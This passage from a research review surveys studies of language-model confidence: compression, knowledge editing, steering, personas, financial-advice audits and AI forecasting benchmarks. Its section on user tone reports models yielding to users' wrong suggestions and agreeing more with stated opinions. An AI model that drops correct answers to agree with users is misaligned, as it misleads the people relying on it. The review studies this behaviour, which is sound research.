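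Some other results seem to conflict because the researchers measured different kinds of confidence. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues, in which 4-bit compression lowered the probability of the right answer, most of all where the original model was already unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) finds that the probability of the answer the model chose holds up while accuracy drops. These findings can both be true. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%, and compression swaps the two, confidence in the right answer falls by 40 points while confidence in the chosen answer stays at 70%.

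The model in *Bits or permutations?* had only 0.6 billion parameters and was overconfident before compression, with an average confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 49%. Compressing it to 4 bits raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.332. This is the reverse of a decoupled shift, because accuracy changed without a matching change in confidence. Asking the same question with the options in a different order gave a better warning than confidence did. When the answers disagreed, the compressed model was less reliable than any single answer suggested.

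*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) examines the facts that a model knew before compression and got wrong afterwards. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in these new errors stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. In several models it was higher for well-known facts than for obscure ones, so users would get less warning of the errors they least expect. Under the strongest compression, models lost 85% to 99% of what they had known, yet their ECE often improved because confidence and accuracy had both fallen to nearly zero. ECE measures only the gap between the two, so it can improve even when a model has become useless.

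### Editing facts

Knowledge edits replace single facts in a model, for example after a company changes its chief executive. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that these edits raise confidence less than accuracy, which leaves the model underconfident. Further edits add to this underconfidence. In *CaseEdit* (2025), a single edit moved most of the probability to the new answer. Later edits to other facts lowered that probability, but not enough to bring the old answer back.

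Edits can also make a model's confidence less reliable on facts they didn't change. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 other facts. Each test question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, gave a genuine update or made a false claim. Anand measured the model's confidence in its choice as the size of the difference between the probabilities of the remembered answer and the passage's answer. The main measure is the average of the error rates for the most confident 10% of decisions, the most confident 20%, and so on up to all decisions. A rise means that confidence has become a worse guide to which decisions are right.

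| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of matching size | 62.5% | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.25% | 0.088 |

The unedited model also scored 62.75% on MMLU. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, while MEMIT calculates the changes to existing weights directly. Both harmed confidence more than random noise severe enough to wreck the model's general knowledge, so simple damage is a poor explanation. Fafuła's study lacks this kind of control. As with removing refusals, the direction of the shift varied. LoRA made the model rely more on its memory and MEMIT made it slightly more likely to accept what it was told, but both reduced discrimination by about the same amount.

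Anand's title also says that this happens without a loss of accuracy, which is too strong. The reported MMLU scores are all multiples of 1/400, which suggests a test of 400 questions, and with so few questions, identical scores could hide a real change of 2 points or more. The LoRA version also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Accuracy fell on a task that MMLU does not represent. When Anand had the models answer from stored search results that included misleading documents, accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 47.1% with LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since on a Mistral model it ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits.

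### Components that inflate stated confidence

The experiments so far used only the model's inputs and outputs. Other researchers have looked inside the model for the parts that produce a confidence rating. A language model consists of layers, each with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced how two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, produce their ratings. They had each model answer a question, then asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 99.

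The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the right ones and kept the cases in which the model's preference for high numbers dropped sharply. They then searched for the connections responsible for this drop. About 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

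These components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and hardly at all to whether it is right. In a control experiment on Qwen, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 units when the researchers inserted the right answer, by 7.7 when they inserted a plausible wrong answer, and by 8.7 when they inserted an unrelated phrase of the same length. These similar drops count against the idea that the components detect errors.

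This holds only for the selected cases. In other cases, which Zhao and colleagues excluded from the main analysis, inserting the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So these models have some internal response to the truth, but it involves different components.

The team then reduced the output of the ten main components while the model rated its confidence. The model had already answered, so its accuracy could not change. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best settings lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama and from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen. Gains on MMLU were smaller. These results show that stated confidence can change substantially, and become better calibrated, while the answer stays the same.

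A low ECE can again be misleading. When the researchers increased the intervention strength on Llama from 0.5 to 0.6, its ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration improved, discrimination probably got worse, with the ratings bunching around the average accuracy. Adjusting the ratings afterwards with a standard formula, without changing the model, gave an ECE of 0.008.

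### Steering confidence

Activation steering is a less selective method. Researchers average a model's activations over confident replies, subtract the average over unconfident ones, and add some multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processes a new question. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used it to shift stated confidence over a wide range. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average rating was 65% without steering, 23% with strong negative steering and 99% with strong positive steering. The model only rated its chances and did not solve the problems, so these results don't show whether steering affected accuracy.

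Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether steering also changes what a model does. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

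Per 100 questions, right answers rose from 20 to 50 and wrong answers from 14 to 43. The additional answers were right about half the time, twice the rate of random guessing, so the model had some useful knowledge about questions it had previously left unanswered. Whether a user benefits depends on the stakes. If the earlier user, who gains 1 from acting on a right answer and loses 3 from acting on a wrong one, acted on every answer, their loss would grow from 21 to 79.

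Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed rule for when to abstain. The 67% figure is partly a result of their method. They measured confidence by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstain option, and they built the steering direction from the same comparison. The model also picks whichever option is most probable. The experiment firmly establishes that an internal intervention can change how often a model answers, but it is less informative about whether the model became surer of its answers or more willing to risk an error.

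Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, tested whether confidence helps a model solve problems. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's activations at the end of a question, to predict whether the model would solve it. The probe was right 70% to 75% of the time. They then steered the model along the probe's direction. On hard mathematics problems, the predicted chance of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. They found similar results on logic puzzles, coding and planning, where accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

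Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model's belief in its own success plays no part in its reasoning. But they used the same probe to choose the steering direction and to measure the effect, which weakens their evidence. If h is the model's activations and d is the probe's direction, the probe computes a score h·d + b and converts it into a probability. Adding αd to the activations raises the score by α‖d‖², whatever happens in the rest of the model. Moving the probability from 0.04 to 0.97 requires raising the score by about 6.7, which a large enough α will always do, so the jump does not prove that the model came to expect success. A separate measure, such as the model's stated confidence, would have been a better check.

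This null result is compatible with the abstention experiment, because deciding whether to answer is different from finding the answer. It is harder to reconcile with Miao and Ungar's finding that stronger steering of confidence reduced accuracy when models solved a problem and rated their confidence in the same reply. The difference in method may explain this. Sanyal and colleagues changed the activations only at the last token of the question, whereas Miao and Ungar changed them at every token of the answer, which could disturb the reasoning at many more points. The directions also differed, since one came from success at solving problems and the other from stated confidence. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it would be unsafe to assume that steering confidence does not affect accuracy. Miao and Ungar avoid the problem by having the model rate its confidence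 in a separate run.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, the rating predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.16. For token probabilities in ordinary models, the difference was close to zero.

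Any signal that drives a decision might predict that decision better than it predicts the truth, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In four models that answer without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Shared quirks could also explain this result, because the confidence rating and the later decision to abstain both require the model to judge a finished answer, while token probabilities come from choosing one.

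Results from Gemma 4 31B's activations were similar. Immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran then steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, but steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

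These findings conflict with the earlier experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in which models' stated confidence had little to do with whether they answered. Those models had to use a numerical penalty to work out when declining was worthwhile, whereas Kumaran's only had to decide whether to stand by an answer. A model may act on its confidence in a direct choice but fail to combine that confidence with a stated penalty.

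Researchers also disagree about how much information a model contains about its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar argue that models contain good information about it but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Their probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with accuracy across groups of questions, and the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence. Kumaran also found nearly perpendicular directions, but the probe for correctness did no better than the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined.

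The choice of questions may explain the difference. Miao and Ungar's tests included mathematics, where the difficulty is often clear from the question, and they averaged accuracy over 50 attempts. Kumaran's probe was used to assess single answers to obscure factual questions. An edit that brings a model's stated confidence in line with its internal signals could therefore help with problems that look hard, but do little when the model has an obscure fact wrong.

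## Prompt experiments: personas, wording and framing

A company deploying a model, or a customer typing a question, can unknowingly change the model's confidence or risk appetite through the wording of a prompt. Prompts are also easy to study because a researcher can keep the model and the question fixed, change one phrase, and attribute any consistent difference in the replies to that phrase.

### Expert, lay and demographic roles

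Many prompts begin by giving the model a persona, such as "You are an expert in physics". *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how personas affect confidence in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. School and college questions came from MMLU, and the hardest came from GPQA, which was written by experts who have or are pursuing doctorates. Each prompt contained ten questions. One prompt asked for the answers, and a separate one asked how many of the ten the model would get right.

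Accuracy stayed about the same in every role, but all three models estimated a higher score for the expert and a lower one for the layperson than they did for themselves. Xu and colleagues show these results in charts without exact figures, so it is unclear whether accuracy stayed within 2 points.

The two prompts also do not quite match. The model answered the questions in the role of a layperson, but for the confidence measure it estimated how many questions a third person, A, described in the prompt, could answer. A low estimate for a layperson is sensible, and the gap arises because the model still answers as well as before when it plays one. The experiment shows that a role changes the estimate but not the model's knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the model becomes less sure of its own answers.

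The demographic test avoids this problem because both prompts told the model it was, for example, a Hispanic woman aged 25 to 39. Llama and Claude became underconfident in every demographic role, and more so as women than as men. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied. Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the variation came from confidence. The findings on race are harder to use because the paper describes Asian personas as more confident than others in one passage and lists them among the underconfident in another.

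The evidence that expert roles improve answers is mixed. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, while irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which personas did not reliably improve factual answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that one small reasoning model's average accuracy fell from 52.6% to 34.4% with an expert persona. It fell to 35.1% with random prompting, so the added text may have caused most of the drop, whatever role it described.

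### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues also propose a remedy: asking the model to estimate, without answering, how many of ten questions it would get right. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) over nine combinations of subject and level. These averages are calculated from the separate results for each combination, because the paper's own column of averages swaps the values for Claude and GPT-4o.

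| Model | One question, with answer | Ten questions, with answers | Ten questions, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The first and last columns differ in two ways, because the remedy puts ten questions in one prompt and leaves out the answers. The second and third columns both use ten questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of answering. Leaving out the answers lowered ECE by 0.10 for Llama, 0.25 for Claude and 0.05 for GPT-4o. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own.

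The remedy can make calibration worse. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171 because the method replaced a good estimate with one that was too low. The method also produces one number for ten questions, so a user cannot tell from it which of the ten answers to doubt.

### Investor personas

Personas also change a model's willingness to take risks, as the aggressive and cautious prompts did in the earlier questionnaire test. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) tested more ordinary personas. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to suppose they were individual investors and gave them a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab 100 times for each persona. Five of its seven questions produce a risk score, and a higher score means more risk tolerance.

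| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor, no details | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| In their 20s → in their 50s | 29.9 → 19.9 | 24.1 → 21.1 | 23.3 → 15.2 |
| Below → above average wealth | 13.2 → 29.6 | 8.1 → 31.0 | 7.1 → 30.8 |
| No → professional experience | 9.6 → 26.8 | 9.0 → 26.0 | 5.2 → 24.1 |
| "Risk-averse" → "risk-seeking" | 11.4 → 39.0 | 9.7 → 34.0 | 9.0 → 38.5 |

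By default, GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive and the other two models as moderate. Gemini gave the same answers every time, and GPT-4o's answers varied the most. Wealth and experience each changed the score by 16 to 24 points, and age changed it by only 3 to 10.

Part of the experience effect is automatic, because one question asks how much the investor knows about investing and another asks which investments they have owned. A persona with no experience therefore loses points for facts stated in the prompt. The default scores are also higher than those for an investor of average wealth (19.2, 17.0 and 18.5). If a model's advice follows its default profile, a client who does not mention their wealth may get advice suited to someone richer.

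### Adapting to the client or changing the forecast

A good advisor should adapt recommendations to the client's preferences and circumstances, for example by recommending less risk to a client who cannot afford losses. But the advisor should not become more pessimistic about the stock market because the client is nervous, since the market's prospects do not depend on who is asking.

As with the venture discussed earlier, the recommendation alone cannot distinguish these cases. In a standard model from finance, the best share of savings to hold in stocks is

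share = m / (γ × s²)

Here m is the expected return on stocks minus the return on a safe investment, s is the volatility of stocks, and γ is the client's caution, as in the utility functions described earlier. If m = 4% and s = 20%, s² is also 0.04, so a client with γ = 2 should hold 50% in stocks and one with γ = 4 should hold 25%. But an advisor that kept γ at 2 and lowered its forecast of m from 4% to 2% would also recommend 25%.

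Researchers can check that a persona changes only the recommendation by asking for the forecast separately under each persona. Cho and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, so their scores could reflect changed forecasts or changed preferences. Their prompts also had the model answer as the investor, and a model imitating a cautious person may reproduce that person's pessimism as well as their preferences. The check matters because Xu and colleagues' demographic results show that describing a person can change an estimate unrelated to preferences.

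### An audit of financial advice

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly models respond to a single answer about risk. They used the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" to none. For 800 households, they gave seven current models the household's age, education, income and wealth from 2007, along with either its 2007 or its 2009 answer. The models recommended a percentage to hold in stocks. Only the answer on risk differed between a household's two prompts, so it must have caused any change in the recommendation beyond random variation.

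The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points. The last column covers the first 200 households.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
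| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column understates the change that a client with a changed answer would see, because it includes the many households that gave the same answer both times. The result does not depend on one phrasing. When Bakshi and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three ways, for instance by telling the model to act in the client's best interest, no model's average change moved by more than 2.5 points.

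Swings were larger for clients under 40 (20.4 points) than for those aged 60 or over (10.0 points). Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models limit how much older clients hold in stocks, so older clients' answers have less effect.

### Why an unreliable answer matters

The client's answer is too imprecise a measurement to justify a large response. In the full survey panel, 41% of households chose a different answer after two years, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. Some may have changed their minds, particularly after the 2008 financial crisis. But in a German and Swiss study with no crisis between its two interviews, 36% of people moved by at least two points on an eleven-point scale within six months. A client could therefore get quite different portfolios on two different days without any real change in their attitude.

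Bakshi and colleagues estimate how far an advisor should trust the answer. They treat it as the client's true attitude plus random error, with a reliability ρ equal to the correlation between repeated answers. The client's other details, such as age and wealth, predict a share R² of the variation in answers. The weight to put on the remaining, unpredicted part of an answer is then

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

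If an answer moves by one level, the advisor's estimate of the client's attitude should move by a third of a level. To test whether the models discounted answers at all, Bakshi and colleagues added a note saying that answers to this question are very reliable. Five of the seven models responded to the answer about as strongly without the note as with it, so they seem to treat an ordinary answer as almost fully reliable. Measured against the one-third standard, advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

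That multiple is less certain than the swings themselves. It assumes that each model's response under the note reflects how much attitude should affect advice by that model's own standard, and that the 0.47 correlation measures reliability rather than real changes of mind. With an assumed reliability of 0.8, six models still overreacted by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly overreacted. The audit also cannot show which portfolio was right or whether anyone would have lost money.

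Warning models in the prompt that a client's answer about risk was unreliable was a poor fix. Most models gave the answer less weight, but they also moved cautious clients towards a moderate portfolio. People who had refused all financial risk got a recommendation of 22% in stocks instead of 4%, which overrode the wishes of anyone who meant what they said.

Having the model ask the client about the difference between answers worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, each client's answer today was one level away from their previous one. Without the question, advice moved by 33.5 points on average. When the model asked and the client said today's answer was a mistake, the change fell to 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, advice moved slightly more than it did without the question. Real clients may be less clear than the scripted ones, but the test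 suggests that the models can adapt properly when they have better information.

### Prompts and forecasting accuracy

The best evidence on whether wording improves forecasts is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025). They gave four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions about events that year, using a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it. The table shows a selection of these prompts. The middle column is the average probability given to the outcome the model rated more likely, calculated as 50% plus the average distance between the forecasts and 50%.

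| Addition to the prompt | Confidence in likelier outcome | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | – |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 63.7% | 0.000 |
| Short "superforecaster" role | 67.1% | −0.001 |
| Reason step by step | 67.2% | −0.011 |
| Reason from frequencies | 65.2% | −0.014 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 67.5% | +0.033 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 69.9% | +0.030 |

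A superforecaster is a person with an exceptional forecasting record, and Bayesian reasoning means revising a starting probability as evidence arrives. In the main analysis, only the last two prompts had a statistically clear effect, and both made the forecasts worse. Three prompts, including the one about frequencies, appeared to help in a simpler analysis, but the gains did not recur in a second study. That study tested 18 longer prompts, some of which combined the more promising ones, and they produced no clear improvement in six models, including two trained to reason at length.

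The superforecaster role raised confidence by 3.7 points with no visible gain in accuracy, which is close to a change in confidence alone. The study is too small to show whether this did any harm. Adding 3.7 points to every forecast would raise a well-calibrated forecaster's Brier score by 0.037², or about 0.001, while the standard error of each estimate was about 0.005. The Bayesian prompt raised confidence by 6.5 points, which by itself would raise a calibrated forecaster's score by only 0.004. That is about a seventh of the observed increase, so the prompt seems to have made the judgements worse as well as more confident.

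Warnings about uncertainty had little effect here or in medicine. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions, with and without notes that the information might be incomplete. The strongest note lowered stated confidence by 1 to 4 points. GPT-5's confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%, while its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.6%.

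Ignoring the note was reasonable, since the questions were unchanged and accuracy hardly moved, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret it as a failure to take uncertainty into account. In their other, more worrying test, they replaced the right option with "insufficient information", and no model chose that more than 38% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, but Llama 3 8B's rose from 91% to 97%. This test is also slightly unfair, because removing the right option does not remove any information about the patient.

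### The user's tone

In an early study, *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou (2023) found that phrases of high certainty in a prompt lowered accuracy by 7% compared with phrases of low certainty. Later studies test the effect of a user's opinion. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong suggestion phrased in 21 ways. How sure the user sounded was among the strongest influences, and "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive phrasing for both right and wrong suggestions. The most harmful phrasing, "We think the answer is X", attributed the opinion to the user and the model together, and cut accuracy from 57% to 28% when the suggestion was wrong.

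Suggestions also changed the models' token probabilities. On the hardest questions, a wrong opinion raised the average log probability of the reply by 0.062, making each token about 6% more probable on average. A right opinion raised it by 0.076. Neither had much effect on the easiest questions. A user who guesses wrong on a hard question may therefore get a more confident wrong answer. Seo and colleagues averaged over all phrasings, so these figures do not show whether a confident user raises the model's confidence more than a hesitant one. However, the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that a user's uncertainty influences the model's.

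*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Parikh asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as cat names and job offers, and measured how often they agreed with the user's pick. In 103 models, the tentative "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than the confident "Luna is the better choice, right?", by 27 points on average. This may be partly because a model can accept that either option might be better. The gap was still 21 points when the user instead asked about going with an option.

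The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Parikh's questions had no right answer, and the models seem to have reacted to the "right?" at the end rather than to the user's certainty. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than with the neutral question, and it was higher in 105 of the 106 models. Stating a firm view therefore made models more agreeable, while asking them to confirm it often did not. Parikh measured only agreement, not how sure the models were.

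### Whether an effect lasts into the next model

Prompt experiments provide strong evidence of cause because only the text differs. They also cost little. Parikh's test costs about a dollar per model, and Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on their main audit and its checks. But each result describes only the models tested, and the next version may respond differently to the same words.

In Parikh's data, adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with a neutral question. In Claude models, the effect went from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect changed sign between older and newer releases in five of six model families, although the older models' effects were mostly too small to be statistically clear. Agreement was higher with "maybe?" than with "right?" in both old and new models. The sign of an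 effect can also depend on the neutral question. When that question was "Should I go with Luna?", "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points on average, with no trend across releases.

Post-training is a likely reason for such differences. Parikh tested four series of open models at successive stages of training. In every series, the finished model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 10 to 28 points, while the base model did not. None of the finished models resisted "right?" as the newest commercial models do, so some later change in training may have produced that resistance. The persona and forecasting studies used models from 2024, so the tests would have to be repeated to learn whether their results hold for current models.

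## Observations of released models: forecasts and advice

Several groups have tested newer models on real events and realistic questions. Live forecasting is an especially clean test because a model cannot have memorised the outcome of a future event.

### Live contests with human forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench tests forecasters by asking for probabilities on questions about economic data, conflicts, politics and similar matters. In October 2025, the best model in its sample was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later projected that the best models would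 match superforecasters in November 2026.

AI models seem to have reached parity with superforecasters early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026 (p = 0.41 for Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others). Failing to find a difference does not prove equality. The superforecasters' forecasts also date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

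A second contest gives a similar picture with fresh human forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets ten professional forecasters against bots, which are programs built around language models. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one and does the same for the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

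| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals won by a statistically clear margin in three of the first four seasons and in neither season of 2026. But the result applies to the best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Ordinary chatbots may also give worse forecasts than these systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

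### Copying the market

About half of ForecastBench's results come from "market questions", which are taken from prediction platforms and let the forecaster see the current market price. A system could score well by repeating that price, so skill is hard to judge from these questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the figure comes from the benchmark's organisers.

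*The copier line* (2026) compares 527 ForecastBench entries with a forecaster that submits the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, two did significantly better: the superforecasters' median, by 0.017 Brier points, and a Cassi AI system from May 2026, by 0.022. Copying the price cannot produce a better score than the price, so at least one AI system seems to add information of its own. Most of the others made their forecasts worse, on balance, by adjusting the market's forecast.

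### Calibration and stakes at the World Cup

A model can match the human crowd's Brier score even if its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, because the score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on 177 past Metaculus questions in which the model's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The researchers then adjusted the model's probabilities with a standard formula that changes the confidence of the forecasts but not their ranking, and its score improved to 0.0934. The claim that the model beat the crowd therefore depended on correcting its confidence afterwards. The researchers did not make the same correction for the crowd, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

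*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested the calibration of four assistants with web search during the football tournament. Each model gave the chances of a win, draw or loss in each of the 104 matches and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money per match. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the outcome that the model rated most likely.

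| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Bets | Average stake | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 0.116 | 73 | $21 | −18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.473 | 0.111 | 55 | $27 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 0.068 | 103 | $84 | +4% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.471 | 0.097 | 104 | $61 | +10% |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.469 | – | – | – | – |

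All four models were underconfident, which is unusual among the results so far. This may be due more to the tournament than to the models. Favourites won more often than the bookmakers' odds implied, and all four models picked the same outcome in 92% of matches, so one good run for favourites would make every model look underconfident.

The differences between models are too small to support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that calibration separates models that accuracy cannot. If the models were underconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was their accuracy minus their ECE, or about 59% for both Gemini and Grok. Gemini has the lower ECE only because it got three fewer matches right.

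The stakes differed much more. The models' probabilities of a win for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, yet Gemini's average bet was four times Claude's. Someone who fully accepted the market's probabilities would not bet at all, because the bookmaker's margin makes every bet lose money on average. The size of the bets therefore reflects small disagreements with the market, a willingness to gamble, or both. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets against the favourite, and those bets lost 24%. With so few bets, the returns are largely luck, but the difference in stakes is large and consistent.

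### Revising a forecast when news arrives

A good forecaster also changes a forecast by the right amount when news arrives, as given by Bayes' rule. If the odds of an event are 1.5 to 1 (a probability of 60%) and the news is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. An advisor that moves only to 65% has underreacted.

Calibration tests can miss this fault. Suppose an advisor was well calibrated before the news and then ignores it. About 60% of the events it put at 60% will still happen, so it remains calibrated overall. But its forecasts are now too low for events the news made more likely and too high for those it made less likely. Its discrimination is therefore weaker than that of a forecaster who used the news.

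Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested updating on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a relevant news item. They asked each model for a forecast with and without the news and compared the change with the change in the human community's forecast. Using the community's forecast instead of the outcome avoids penalising a sensible forecast because an unlikely event later happened. The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the community's (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. After the news, every model's forecasts were further from the community's than before.

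The method may explain part of this. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not report a change of 3 percentage points, while any change in the community's forecast counted as a movement, however small. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone, the two larger reasoning models agreed with the community in 47% and 49% of cases. So the models judged the direction of the news better than their numerical forecasts showed. However, a measure based on token probabilities, which avoids the coarse scale, gave results as poor as the stated forecasts.

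The larger reasoning models did worse when given all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item. They more often reported movement when the community forecast had not moved. All of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about the systems that search for news, combine many forecasts, and now match professional forecasters.

### Stock-return forecasts

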